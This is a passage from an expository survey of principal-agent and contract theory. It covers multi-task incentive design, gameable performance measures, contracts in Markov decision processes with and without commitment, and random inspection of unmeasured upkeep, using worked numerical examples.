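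These percentages assume equal and independent effort costs. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) lets agents differ in which tasks they find hard, so the surplus lost under a given measure depends on the agent. If upkeep has twice the effort cost of ticket work, the plain ticket count achieves two-thirds of the best surplus instead of half, because the ideal plan includes less upkeep. If ticket work has twice the effort cost of upkeep, the share falls to one-third.

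Budde considers tasks that make each other easier. In his example, only one of two tasks has value, and a measure that counts both equally has a squared cosine of one half. Its actual share of the surplus is three-quarters, because working on the worthless task lowers the cost of the valuable one, so even an ideal plan would include some work on both. For a sufficiently risk-averse agent, this distorted measure is better than a perfectly aligned one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. The angle between b and p is therefore a suitable test of alignment when tasks are independent and equally costly. In general, alignment should be judged by comparing the efforts a measure produces with the ideal efforts, with each weighted by its cost.

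### Why a high correlation is not enough

An owner choosing a measure will probably pick one that has correlated in past records with the results he cares about. Those records show how people behaved before he tied pay to the measure. In the bottom row's example, if nobody has yet had a reason to split entries, the third effort is zero for every maintainer on record, so the measure equals true value and the correlation is perfect. But the angle depends on what each action would do to the measure, including actions that nobody has taken.

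The mistake can be worse than having no incentive. Suppose splitting entries is twice as effective at raising the measure as real work, so that p = (1, 1, 2). The records look exactly the same, and the owner trusts them and sets a rate of 1. The maintainer responds with efforts of (1, 1, 2). Her work is worth 2 to him but costs her 3, which he has to cover to keep her, so the surplus is −1. The best rate would have been one-third.

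A correlation can also be high because people vary only in how much they do. If every maintainer splits her week evenly and some work harder than others, the ticket count predicts total value perfectly, although its squared cosine is one half. Enough noise can obscure the effect of effort and make the correlation low even for a measure with no distortion.

Baker uses this distinction to explain why informative measures become less informative once pay depends on them. His example, as Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) recount it in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, is a school system that gives pupils standardised tests but does not pay teachers by the results. The scores are informative as long as nobody teaches to the test, but a bonus would give teachers a reason to do so. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that teachers may have that reason even without a bonus, because good scores can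 make them look talented and lead to a later raise or a better class. They use the same logic to defend bureaucratic promotion rules. An employer who promotes strictly on verifiable results removes the incentive to impress in other, less valuable ways, but risks promoting the less able candidate.

### When a second measure helps

The owner needs at least two measures to change the mix of effort, which he does by adjusting their relative weights. Suppose he has the noiseless ticket count, p = (1, 0), and an annual customer rating that reflects tickets and upkeep equally, p = (1, 1), but is very noisy, with rs² = 4. Paying on the ticket count alone achieves half the best surplus, and paying on the rating alone achieves a third. Thiele's formula for the best weights gives a rate of 0.8 on tickets and 0.2 on the rating. The maintainer's efforts are then 1.0 on tickets and 0.2 on upkeep, and the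 surplus rises to 60% of the best.

The same model gives a general condition for adding a new measure. Once the owner has set the best rate on his existing measure, a gap gᵢ = bᵢ − eᵢ remains between each action's value and the effort the maintainer gives it. Let q be the effects of her actions on a new measure whose errors are independent of the old one's. The new measure is worth using whenever q·g is not zero, because a very small payment on it brings a gain proportional to the payment, while the cost of risk grows with the square of the payment and is at first negligible. More noise in the new measure reduces the weight it should get, but never to zero. The model leaves out the cost of measuring, which may not be worth paying when the weight is close to zero.

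When q·g is negative, the owner should deduct pay as the new measure rises. In the case with split entries, the gap is positive for the two useful tasks and negative for the gaming. If an auditor can estimate the amount of splitting, with rs² = 1, the best contract pays 0.8 on the main measure and −0.4 on the auditor's estimate. The share of the best surplus then rises from 67% to 80%.

Thiele proves that a principal can always produce the ideal mix of effort if he has at least as many measures as tasks and the measures are independent in what they reward. The principal will seldom want to do this, because it would often mean putting heavy weight on a noisy measure. The ideal mix is the best choice only if the noise in the measures follows a particular pattern. For example, if tickets and upkeep each have a separate measure, the two measures would have to be equally noisy.

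Car dealerships appear to combine measures in this way. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives (2004)*, a study of their managers' contracts, found that firms seem to base the main bonus on the best single measure and use others to rebalance effort across tasks. When an extra measure is too poor to carry much weight, a firm can partly make up for it by choosing a manager who cares about the task it measures. Chaigneau and Sahuguet offer this as a reason why firms committed to environmental and social goals often tie little pay to those goals but hire chief executives who care about them.

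### Which efforts a score can induce

Teachers, lenders and review sites also reward what they can measure, but often with a grade or a rank instead of money. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which kinds of effort such an evaluator can bring about. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort, say the hours in a week, and divides it among several actions. The actions produce *features*, the quantities the evaluator can see. An hour of action j adds αⱼᵢ to the input of feature i, and the feature rises with its total input, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent divides her hours to maximise it. The model has no noise, and the evaluator loses nothing by giving a high score.

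The rule must be *monotone*, meaning that improving a feature never lowers the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan require this because every feature also rises with effort the evaluator wants to encourage. This requirement excludes deductions like the one for split entries.

In their main example, a teacher grades a student on a test and homework. The student can raise both marks by studying, or raise just one by cheating on the test or copying the homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, so studying is the less efficient way to raise either mark. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If each mark counts for half the grade, she studies, because an hour of study adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. With these numbers, she studies whenever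 the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

Now suppose an hour of study adds only 1 to each mark. The student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, leaving 20 minutes to raise them further. No monotone rule can make her study, because she can always replace the hour of study with a mix of cheating and copying that earns higher marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that swaps of this kind are the only obstacle. If an agent splits an hour among a set of actions, she might be able to make every feature at least as high by spending less time in another way. If this is possible for some split, no monotone rule can induce her to use all of those actions. If it is possible for no split, some rule makes any division of her time among them a best response. Whether the evaluator can induce a set of actions therefore depends only on the α's. The agent's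 budget and the rate of diminishing returns affect which weights the evaluator needs.

An evaluator can do all of this with a linear score, which adds up the features with fixed non-negative weights. The proof uses linear programming duality. Finding the quickest substitute for the desired hour means minimising total time without letting any feature fall. This problem has a dual with the same optimal value, in which one chooses how many points each feature is worth, such that no action earns more than 1 point an hour. When the quickest substitute takes a full hour, some choice of points lets the desired actions earn exactly 1 an hour and no action earn more. Dividing each feature's points by how steeply that feature is rising at the desired profile gives the weights. This justification for linear scores differs from those based on risk or worst cases, since the model has neither.

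An evaluator may be able to induce either of two actions separately but not both together. Suppose each of two good actions adds 3 an hour to a different feature, while a bad action adds 2 an hour to both features. If the evaluator puts all the weight on one feature, the agent chooses the good action that raises it. But an hour split evenly between the good actions adds 1.5 to each feature, and the bad action adds as much in 45 minutes. An evaluator who wants a mix of actions therefore has to search for combinations that can't be replaced this way. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. The problem is tractable when the desired actions are few or can all be induced together.

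Their theorem covers a single agent or a group of identical ones, and they leave mixed groups open. Linear scores can fail for a mixed group. Suppose marks rise in proportion to effort, and one student gains 5 an hour instead of 3 from cheating on the test, while another gains 5 an hour instead of 3 from copying homework. The first studies only if the test counts for between 33% and 40% of the grade, and the second only if it counts for between 60% and 67%, so no fixed weights work for both. Both would study if the grade were the lower of the two marks, because neither can raise both marks as quickly by cheating and copying. The theorem also assumes that the teacher knows how well each form of cheating works, but a student may find one the teacher has not thought of.

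### Published scores and the metrics behind them

The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, collects hundreds of metrics from hospitals, such as death and readmission rates, and condenses them into a published rating. In *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) ask how few scores an agency can publish while guaranteeing that a hospital that improves on the scores also improves on the metrics. They cite the healthcare company PacifiCare, which began rewarding certain procedures in 2003. Several metrics outside the scheme then got worse.

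Their strictest requirement, the *improvement objective*, is that no metric falls unless some score falls, with every metric oriented so that higher is better. Whether a short list of scores can meet it depends on how the metrics can move together. Linear scores meet it exactly when, for every move a hospital could make, the change in each metric can be written as a sum of the changes in the scores, with non-negative weights.

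Kabra and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of metrics. If a hospital's results on pneumonia deaths and COVID-19 deaths always improve together, one by half as much as the other, publishing either one is enough. But if preventing pneumonia deaths always requires more of the excessive antibiotic use that the agency also tracks, the agency has to publish both metrics, because a hospital could raise any single score by letting one of them get worse. With both published, the guarantee holds only trivially, because no hospital can improve one metric without worsening the other.

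Allowing negative weights can reduce the number of scores an agency has to publish. In another example, the first and third of four metrics always add up to the same total as the second and fourth. The agency needs four scores if it publishes selected metrics or weighted sums that never fall when the metrics improve, but only three if weights can be negative. One of those three gives the third and fourth metrics a weight of −¼ each, so a hospital that raises both by a point and changes nothing else lowers that score by half a point. Few hospitals would accept such a rating, and the Medicare agency wants its scores to rise when the metrics do.

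A weaker requirement, the *optimality objective*, is much easier to meet. It requires only that a hospital that has raised its scores as far as possible could not improve any metric without worsening another. A single weighted average with positive weights on all the metrics meets this requirement. Before reaching that point, however, a hospital may raise its average by gaining three points on one metric and losing one on another. An agency that cares about every metric at every stage therefore needs the stricter guarantee. Kabra and colleagues prove that a monotone set of scores that provides the stricter guarantee also meets the optimality objective.

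In the stricter case, the agency can publish fewer metrics only if the ties between metrics hold exactly. If a hospital can change its pneumonia and COVID-19 results even slightly independently, the agency has to publish both, however strongly they correlate in its data. Hospitals can often do this by shifting staff between wards or avoiding the sickest patients. Kabra and colleagues cite evidence that Medicare's ratings have encouraged hospitals to select patients in order to keep readmissions low. The agency therefore has to know how hospitals could change their results, including in ways that none has yet had a reason to try. Even then, the guarantee covers only the metrics the agency started with, so a hospital could improve every published score while neglecting care that none of those metrics measures.

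## Theory: contracts in a Markov decision process

In the models so far, the agent works once, the principal pays, and the contract ends. A maintainer who ships one release after another also considers how today's work will affect her later pay. She may accept a small bonus now if a good result leads to a better-paid job, and turn down a larger one if the result leads to a worse-paid job. A principal-agent MDP models this by placing a hidden-action problem in every state of an MDP.

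### States, outcomes and the order of moves

In Ivanov and colleagues' definition, the principal and the agent both see the current state s, but only the agent sees her action a, which costs her c(s, a). The action produces an outcome o with probability P(o | s, a). Both parties see the outcome, which is worth r(s, o) to the principal and determines the probabilities of the next state. A contract b promises a payment b(o) for each outcome, and under limited liability no payment is negative. The order of moves is the same in every step.

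1. The principal sees the state and offers a contract.
2. The agent sees the state and the contract, and chooses an action.
3. The outcome occurs. The principal collects its value and pays b(o).
4. The process moves to the next state.

The principal's policy assigns a contract to each state, and the agent's policy assigns an action to each pair of state and contract. Both know all the costs and probabilities, and each maximises their own expected total payoff over a fixed number of steps. One of the agent's actions has zero cost, so she can always accept a contract and do nothing.

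Both parties are risk-neutral, unlike the agent in Holmström and Milgrom's model, so the difficulty comes from the combination of limited liability and hidden actions. The principal often has to leave the agent with some profit because he cannot fine her for bad results.

### Working backwards from the last step

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, solve the model by starting at the last step. In their version the outcome is simply the next state, which can include anything the parties have just observed. Let U(s′) and V(s′) be what the agent and the principal expect to earn in total from the next step onwards if the next state is s′. After the last step both are zero. An agent who is offered contract b in state s expects action a to bring her

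W(s, a; b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ b(s′) + U(s′) ] − c(s, a),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. She picks the action with the highest W. This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP, with the contract's payments as rewards.

The principal then asks, for each action in turn, what the cheapest contract is that makes the agent choose it. He minimises the expected payment

Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′)

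subject to b(s′) ≥ 0 for every s′ and W(s, a; b) ≥ W(s, a′; b) for every other action a′. The payments enter all of these expressions linearly, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Some actions may have no solution, because no contract can make the agent prefer them, and he rules those out.

Call the cheapest contract for action a b_a, and let r(s, a) be the action's expected value to the principal in this step. Inducing the action is worth

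Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ V(s′) − b_a(s′) ]

to him in total. He induces the action with the highest Q, which becomes his value for state s, and the agent's W under that contract becomes hers. With both values known for every state, he can move back one step and repeat the procedure.

The last step is the one-off problem that Dütting and colleagues describe. Earlier steps differ only through U(s′). The principal can pay the agent less now if the action he wants tends to lead to states where she will earn well, but he has to pay her more if it leads away from them.

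The method solves one small linear program for each state, action and step. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, it solves 200 programs instead of checking all 2¹⁰⁰ plans the agent might follow.

### Two releases in a row

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the model with two steps and three states. In the software company, the maintainer ships two releases, and the three states are the start, after a successful first release, and after a failed one. For each release, she can either work carefully at a cost of 0.8 and succeed with probability 0.9, or do the minimum at no cost and succeed with probability 0.1. A success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the owner, and a failure is worth nothing.

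For the second release, a bonus of b for success makes careful work worthwhile to her if

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b,

so the smallest sufficient bonus is 1. The owner then earns 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5 on average, and she keeps 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If he offered no bonus, she would do the minimum and he would earn 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.16. He therefore pays the bonus.

He does so whether the first release succeeded or failed, because the second release is the same job in either case. The maintainer expects 0.1 from the second release either way, so her future pay gives her no reason to work carefully on the first. The owner therefore has to offer the full bonus of 1 for the first release too. Over both releases he expects to earn 1.0 and she expects 0.2.

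She keeps this 0.2 only because the owner can't see her work. If he could, he would pay 0.8 for careful work and nothing otherwise, and keep the whole surplus of 1.2. With a bonus for success, he also has to pay enough that she prefers careful work to doing the minimum and perhaps earning the bonus by luck.

### When the owner can bind himself

This solution is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that stay optimal from every state onward. Whatever has happened, the owner offers the contract that is best for him from then on. With *commitment*, he can instead bind himself in advance to a contract that he will later want to change.

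Suppose he announces that he will offer no bonus for the second release if the first one fails. Success at the first release now also brings the maintainer the second bonus, whose expected profit to her is 0.1. A first bonus of 0.9 is therefore enough to make her work carefully. The owner expects

0.9 × (14/9 − 0.9 + 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.1 × 14/9) = 1.04 + 0.016 ≈ 1.056.

Ivanov and colleagues calculate 1.04 in their appendix. They count the owner's earnings after a failed first release as zero, but a maintainer doing the minimum still succeeds one time in ten. Including the earnings from those successes gives 19/18, or about 1.056, and commitment still helps the owner.

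| | First bonus | Second bonus after success | Second bonus after failure | Owner | Maintainer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.200 |
| Commitment | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.056 | 0.100 | 1.156 |
| Commitment, all pay at the end | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.056 | 0.100 | 1.156 |

The threat saves the owner 0.1 on a bonus that he pays nine times in ten, a gain of 0.09. One time in ten he has to carry out the threat, which lowers his earnings on the second release from 0.5 to 0.16 and costs him 0.034 on average. The maintainer loses 0.1, more than the owner's net gain, so the total falls. The last row shows that the owner could also pay a single prize of 2 for two successes in a row.

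A good-faith promise is not enough to secure either committed contract. After a failed first release, the owner and the maintainer would both gain by dropping the threat and agreeing on the usual bonus of 1. Under the single prize, the owner would also want to cut the prize to 1 after the first success, since that would be enough to keep the maintainer working. A written contract that neither side can reopen would solve both problems, though the parties may be tempted to reopen it when both would gain.

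Ivanov and colleagues prefer subgame perfection for this reason, and also because the threat can punish an agent for bad luck. A maintainer who did careful work on the first release still has a one in ten chance of losing the second bonus. An agent who is still learning will sometimes try a poor action or make a mistake, and both parties are then worse off.

The owner would also be slightly better off if a failed release ended the project, even though continuing after a failure is profitable. Nobody would have to commit to anything, because there would be no second job to offer. A first bonus of 0.9 would again be enough, and he would earn exactly 1.04.

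Threats work here because the maintainer has a future profit to lose. If the owner could observe her actions, he would pay her only enough to compensate her for the work, leaving no profit he could threaten to take away. Ivanov and colleagues find that in this case the subgame-perfect solution is also the best one the owner could commit to. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports a related result for a different dynamic model with no private information, where, under certain conditions, commitment adds nothing once incentives can depend on history.

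### Why a committed owner needs a memory

In an ordinary MDP, the best policy need not depend on how the process reached the current state. The owner in the two-release example did not need this history either, because the state recorded whether the first release had succeeded. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a committed principal can lose money by ignoring the past when the state does not record it.

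In their example, the agent first chooses between a useful job, which costs her 1/4 and brings the principal 1, and doing nothing. The two choices lead through different intermediate states to the same final state, where a second job waits. Doing it properly costs her 1/2 and always brings the principal 2. Doing it carelessly costs her 1/8 and brings him 2 only half the time. To get proper work he has to pay at least 3/4 for the good result, since

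b − 1/2 ≥ b/2 − 1/8

only if b is at least 3/4. This leaves her a profit of 1/4 and him 5/4.

A contract that depends only on the current state must offer the same 3/4 to every agent who reaches the second job. The agent therefore gains nothing later from doing the first job, so the principal has to pay her 1/4 for it. He earns 1 − 1/4 + 5/4 = 2. A contract with memory can offer the 3/4 only to an agent who came through the first job's intermediate state. Her profit of 1/4 on the second job then compensates her for the first, and the principal earns 1 + 5/4 = 9/4.

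The principal loses nothing by making the threat in this case, because the first job never fails and he never has to carry it out. He takes the entire surplus, which he could not do in the two-release example because careful work sometimes led to failure.

Redefining the state to include the full history would restore the Markov property. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so even writing down a contract for each would soon be impossible.

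### Keeping track of a promise

The principal only has to remember how much total utility he has promised the agent from now on, not the full history. Economists have used this idea since *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987) showed that the agent's expected future utility could serve as a state variable in an infinitely repeated problem. *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (2025) still calls this the standard method for dynamic contracts, although some economists instead track Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much keeping earlier promises reduces the principal's payoff.

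In the two-release example, let F(u) be the most the owner can earn from the second release if the maintainer must get an expected utility of u from it. If u = 0, he offers no bonus and earns 0.16. If u = 0.1, he offers a bonus of 1 and earns 0.5. Anything he promises her beyond 0.1 is a transfer from him to her, so F(u) = 0.6 − u for u above 0.1.

At the first release he chooses a bonus b and two promises, u₁ after a success and u₀ after a failure. Careful work is worthwhile to her if

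b + u₁ − u₀ ≥ 1.

Without commitment, both promises are 0.1, where F is highest, and the first bonus b has to be 1. With commitment, the principal sets u₀ to zero. He can then promise 0.1 after a success and pay a first bonus of 0.9, or promise 1 after a success and pay no first bonus. These are the two committed contracts in the table.

Bollini and colleagues extend this to any principal-agent MDP with a fixed number of steps. In what they call a promise-form policy, the contract and the recommended action depend on the current state and the current promise u. A further rule sets a new promise u′(s′) for each possible next state. The policy is honest if the promises add up:

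Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ b(s′) + u′(s′) ] − c(s, a) = u.

The agent's incentive conditions are the same as in Wu and colleagues' linear program, except that the promise u′(s′) replaces her future value U(s′). Wu and colleagues take the agent's future value as given because the principal's later interests determine it, but a committed principal chooses it. Bollini and colleagues prove that there is always an honest promise-form policy that earns the principal as much as the best policy with full memory.

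To find a nearly optimal one, they restrict promises to a fine grid and fill in a table, again from the last step backwards, of the most the principal can earn in each state for each promise. Rounding the promises means that the agent might gain slightly, by up to some ε, from ignoring a recommendation. A small gain for her could still be a disaster for the principal, so they repair the contracts by replacing each payment b with

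(1 − √ε) b + √ε × (the principal's reward).

The agent now receives a small share of the principal's reward. If she then departs from a recommendation, the departure can reduce the principal's profit under the old contracts by at most √ε. Otherwise, she would lose more through her share than she gains from departing, which is at most ε. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the change reduces the principal's total profit over H steps by at most (H + 1)√ε. Carroll's defence of linear contracts, in which the agent's share ties her interests to the principal's, uses much the same reasoning.

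The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε, but the grid can still be very large. For ten steps, payments of at most 1 and a loss guaranteed to be no more than 0.11, the theorem's grid has about 40 million promises for each state. A coarser grid may do well in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

### Three versions of the problem

Bollini and colleagues also prove that finding the best committed policy without memory is NP-hard, as is getting within a certain fixed percentage of its value. Wu and colleagues have a fast method for finding contracts that also depend only on the current state and step. The results differ because the two papers make different assumptions about what the principal can commit to.

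| Principal's options | Difficulty | Owner's total, two releases | Principal's total, two jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Exact solution in polynomial time | 1.000 | 2 |
| Commitment without memory | NP-hard, even approximately | 1.056 | 2 |
| Commitment with memory | Near-optimal solution in polynomial time | 1.056 | 2.25 |

In Wu and colleagues' problem, the principal announces and commits to all his contracts at the start of the process. They remark that this involves no loss of generality, because he can predict how the agent will respond. But their solution sets each later contract to whatever is best for him from that state onwards before setting the earlier ones, so it can never include a threat that he would regret carrying out. Applied to the two releases, it gives 1.0, although contracts that depend only on the state can earn 1.056. Their theorem therefore solves the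 problem without commitment, and Bollini and colleagues read it the same way.

Without commitment, the principal can choose the contract for each state separately once he knows the values of later states. With commitment but no memory, the contract in a state also rewards or punishes the agent for everything that might lead there, and one contract has to serve all those purposes. The hardness proof builds on the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every link. Each link becomes a state from which the agent can move, at a cost of 1/4, to a state for either of its end points. The principal has to decide at which end points to pay the agent enough to make the move worthwhile, and each one he chooses affects every link that meets there.

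Memory removes this conflict because the principal can offer different contracts in the same state to agents who took different routes. The larger set of contracts is therefore easier to search. Many other optimisation problems also become easier when separate decisions no longer have to be equal.

### When the parties see different things

Both parties in these models see the state. In practice, the maintainer may know how tangled the code is, while the owner knows only which customers are about to leave. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a general model in which each party has private information at every step. The principal commits in advance to how he will respond to every report. At each step, the agent reports what she has seen, truthfully or not. The principal then recommends an action, and this recommendation can reveal something about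 his own information. Both then act at the same time.

Finding his best policy is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This is because the model includes the problem of a single decision-maker who cannot see the state of an MDP, which is already PSPACE-hard. Wu and colleagues assume an observable state partly to avoid this difficulty.

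Gan and colleagues find an efficient method for the case in which, at the end of each step, both parties learn the state and everything that happened. Working backwards from the last step, they use polygons to approximate, for each situation, the set of pairs of payoffs to the principal and the agent that some committed policy could produce from then on. For any payoff to the agent, the upper edge of the set gives the most the principal can earn, as F did for the second release. The method gets within any chosen ε of the best policy, in time polynomial in 1/ε.

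Both parties have to learn the full history. If only the principal learns it, the problem stays PSPACE-hard, because the agent still has to plan without knowing the state. Under this condition the principal also learns the agent's past actions, so he can punish a particular action at the next step. Bollini and colleagues assume that both parties can always see the state but that the principal never sees the agent's actions. Neither method covers a maintainer who permanently knows more than the owner about both the code and her own work.

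### A fixed budget for bonuses

A principal may also have a fixed budget. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, consider a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for trying little-used roads. The principal sees the agent's actions and can attach a bonus to any action in any state, as long as all the bonuses on offer, including those for states the agent never visits, add up to no more than the budget B. She does not count the bonuses as a cost, because unspent budget is worth nothing to her.

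In one of their examples, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to him and 2 to the principal. Her favourite is worth 6 to him and 5 to her, so she would need a budget of 2 to make him take it. With a budget of 1, her best option is to offer all of it as a bonus for a third route, worth 7 to him and 3.5 to her. He is then indifferent between that route and his favourite, and by the usual convention he takes the one she prefers.

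The problem is NP-hard even in a very simple process. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of several places, each with a job that costs him something and is worth something to the principal. She must decide which jobs to fund before knowing where he will go. Suppose there are three equally likely places, their jobs cost 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 9, 7 and 7, and her budget is 10. The first job has the most value per unit of cost, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others. Funding the other two is better, since they are worth 14 together. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size.

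In the model of Wu and colleagues, choosing among the same three jobs would be easy, because the principal could consider each one separately and fund it if it is worth more than it costs. In this example, the decisions depend on each other because the jobs share a budget.

Ben-Porat and colleagues give efficient approximations for two kinds of process. In the first, each state can be reached by only one route, so the process forms a tree. If the principal may exceed her budget by a small percentage, their algorithm earns her at least as much as the best plan within the original budget. This works because a bonus scheme with no waste leaves the agent exactly as well off as he would be without bonuses, so his value in each state is known in advance. In the second, each action has only one possible result. For a process of H steps, the algorithm needs an extra budget of Hε and comes within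 Hε of the best plan. Neither result covers processes that both involve chance and let different routes meet in the same state.

### When the agent has the wrong model

All of these methods assume that the agent and the principal agree on the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Yılmaz and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the backward method. If their principal also knows the agent's mistaken probabilities, the linear program uses both sets. The principal minimises the expected payment under the true probabilities, because they determine what he will actually pay. The incentive conditions use the agent's probabilities, since she chooses her actions based on them.

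Suppose the maintainer thinks that careful work succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, but correctly thinks that the minimum succeeds with probability 0.1. A bonus b then has to satisfy 0.8b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, so the owner has to pay about 1.14 instead of 1. The maintainer's pessimism reduces the owner's earnings per release from 0.5 to 0.37 and raises her own actual profit from 0.1 to 0.23.

Other mistakes by the maintainer help the owner. Suppose that careful work has a 1% chance of producing a runaway hit, that minimal work never produces one, and that the maintainer believes the chance with careful work is 10%. The owner can offer a prize of 8 for a hit and nothing for an ordinary success. She values this offer at 0.8, which just covers her costs, so she works carefully. On average, he pays 0.08 and she loses 0.72.

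This explains why the principal in the simulations of Yılmaz and colleagues promised more but paid out less, and why he earned more than with a well-informed agent. The linear program puts payments on outcomes that the agent thinks are more likely than they are. Limited liability does not protect her, because it only stops the principal from charging her, and her losses come from unpaid effort. However, the simulated agent never revises her model. A real maintainer who saw a hundred careful releases produce one hit would probably stop working for the prize.

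The principal may also have to find out what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues give the principal a list of about 300 candidate models and let him update their probabilities after each round. He can learn about the agent's beliefs only from her choices, because the outcomes follow the true probabilities. This version therefore requires him to see her actions after she takes them. When each round had three steps and the list included her actual model, he identified it. With one step per round, he sometimes settled on a wrong model, because she rarely or never visited some of the situations where he could have distinguished the candidates.

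The accuracy of his estimate of her model did not reliably predict his earnings. Some small errors reduced them a lot, and some larger ones had little effect. The two-release example suggests why. If the maintainer believes that careful work raises the chance of success by 0.79, and the owner thinks she believes it is 0.80, he will offer a bonus of 1 and she will do the minimum. His earnings from that release fall from 0.5 to about 0.06, although a bonus of 1.02 would have been enough to make her work carefully. Yılmaz and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee yet for how quickly their principal learns, and they leave the case of hidden actions to future work.

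## Theory: neglected tasks whose effects appear later

In the example of clean and tangled code, a maintainer paid per ticket may still do upkeep if she is patient enough. More generally, an MDP can represent several tasks if the action in each period is a division of effort among them. The reward is the measured output, and the state includes the accumulated effect of the unmeasured task.

### Sound code and worn code

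Suppose the code is either sound or worn at the start of each week. The maintainer can spend the whole week on tickets or split it between tickets and upkeep, and either choice takes the same effort.

| | Tickets closed if code is sound | Tickets closed if code is worn | Code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket work | 10 | 4 | Worn |
| Mixed work | 6 | 0 | Sound |

The owner pays per ticket, so we can count her payoff in units of one ticket's pay. In either state, mixed work costs her 4 tickets this week. Leaving the code sound brings her 6 more tickets next week, whichever kind of work she does then. The benefit ends there, because the state after next week depends only on what she does next week. In terms of the value function, v(sound) − v(worn) = 6. She therefore does the unpaid upkeep when

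6γ > 4, or γ > 2/3.

If the code starts out sound and the discount factor is 0.9, permanent mixed work is worth 60 to her and permanent ticket work is worth 46. At a discount factor of 0.5, mixed work is worth 12 and ticket work 14. At 2/3, both are worth 18.

Changing the ticket rate does not move this threshold, because it scales the 4 and the 6 equally. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, lowering the rate protects upkeep, but here that would work only if the owner cut the rate to zero and she then did whatever he asked.

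To maintain the code, she must also expect her job to last. In a week she knows is her last, she does only ticket work, however patient she is. If her discount factor is 0.9 but every week has a 30% chance of being her last, next week's 6 tickets are worth only 6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 3.78 to her, so she lets the code wear. Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, find a similar problem among managers who can inflate their performance measure at the firm's expense. The best contract defers their pay, but they still manipulate the measure more in their final years in office.

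If the owner can see the state of the code, he can make up for her impatience with a bonus b at the end of each week in which she leaves it sound. She then does upkeep if b + 6γ ≥ 4, so the smallest sufficient bonus is

b = 4 − 6γ.

At γ = 0.5, the bonus equals the pay for one ticket. If he pays it a week later, he has to divide it by γ, which raises it to the pay for two tickets. With the prompt bonus, he eventually gets 6 tickets a week for the pay of 7, instead of 4 for the pay of 4. Even if he cares only about tickets, the bonus is worthwhile in the long run when a ticket is worth more than 1.5 times what he pays for it.

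### Upkeep that never reaches the ticket count

Patience replaces measurement only to the extent that neglect makes the maintainer lose tickets later. Let k be the number of tickets she loses next week if the code is worn (6 in the example above). She still loses 4 tickets now by doing mixed work, so the condition becomes kγ > 4 and the bonus becomes 4 − kγ, or zero if that is negative.

| Tickets lost next week (k) | Discount factor needed without a bonus | Bonus at γ = 0.5 | Bonus at γ = 0.9 |
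|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Above 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Above 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | None is enough | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | None is enough | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0 | None is enough | 4 | 4 |

Fixing a security hole that no user ever reports belongs in the bottom row, where a patient maintainer needs the same bonus as an impatient one. Patience is also not enough in the rows for 2 and 4, where neglecting the work loses her some tickets, but too few to justify the time it takes. For all of this work, the owner has to find another way to observe the code.

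### Inspecting at random

Inspecting every week may be expensive. Suppose the owner instead inspects with probability q after the week's work, and pays a bonus B if he finds the code sound. A maintainer who does not mind risk responds to the expected bonus, so he needs

B = (4 − 6γ) / q.

If γ = 0.5 and he inspects one week in ten, the bonus B equals the pay for ten tickets. His expected payment is still one ticket's pay a week, and he does only a tenth of the inspections. He could inspect even less often and pay a larger bonus each time, but her pay would become riskier. The variance of her weekly bonus is 9 at one inspection in ten and 99 at one in a hundred, and a risk-averse maintainer would want compensation for the added risk.

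Inspection errors also raise the cost. If the inspector judges the code correctly only 80% of the time, leaving it sound raises her chance of passing an inspection from 20% to 80%. The bonus must then be about 16.7, and the expected payment rises from 1 to 1.33.

The inspections have to be unpredictable in this example. If the owner announced that he would inspect every tenth week, a maintainer with γ = 0.5 would do nine weeks of ticket work and then one week of mixed work. She would be less able to do this if the code took months to repair.

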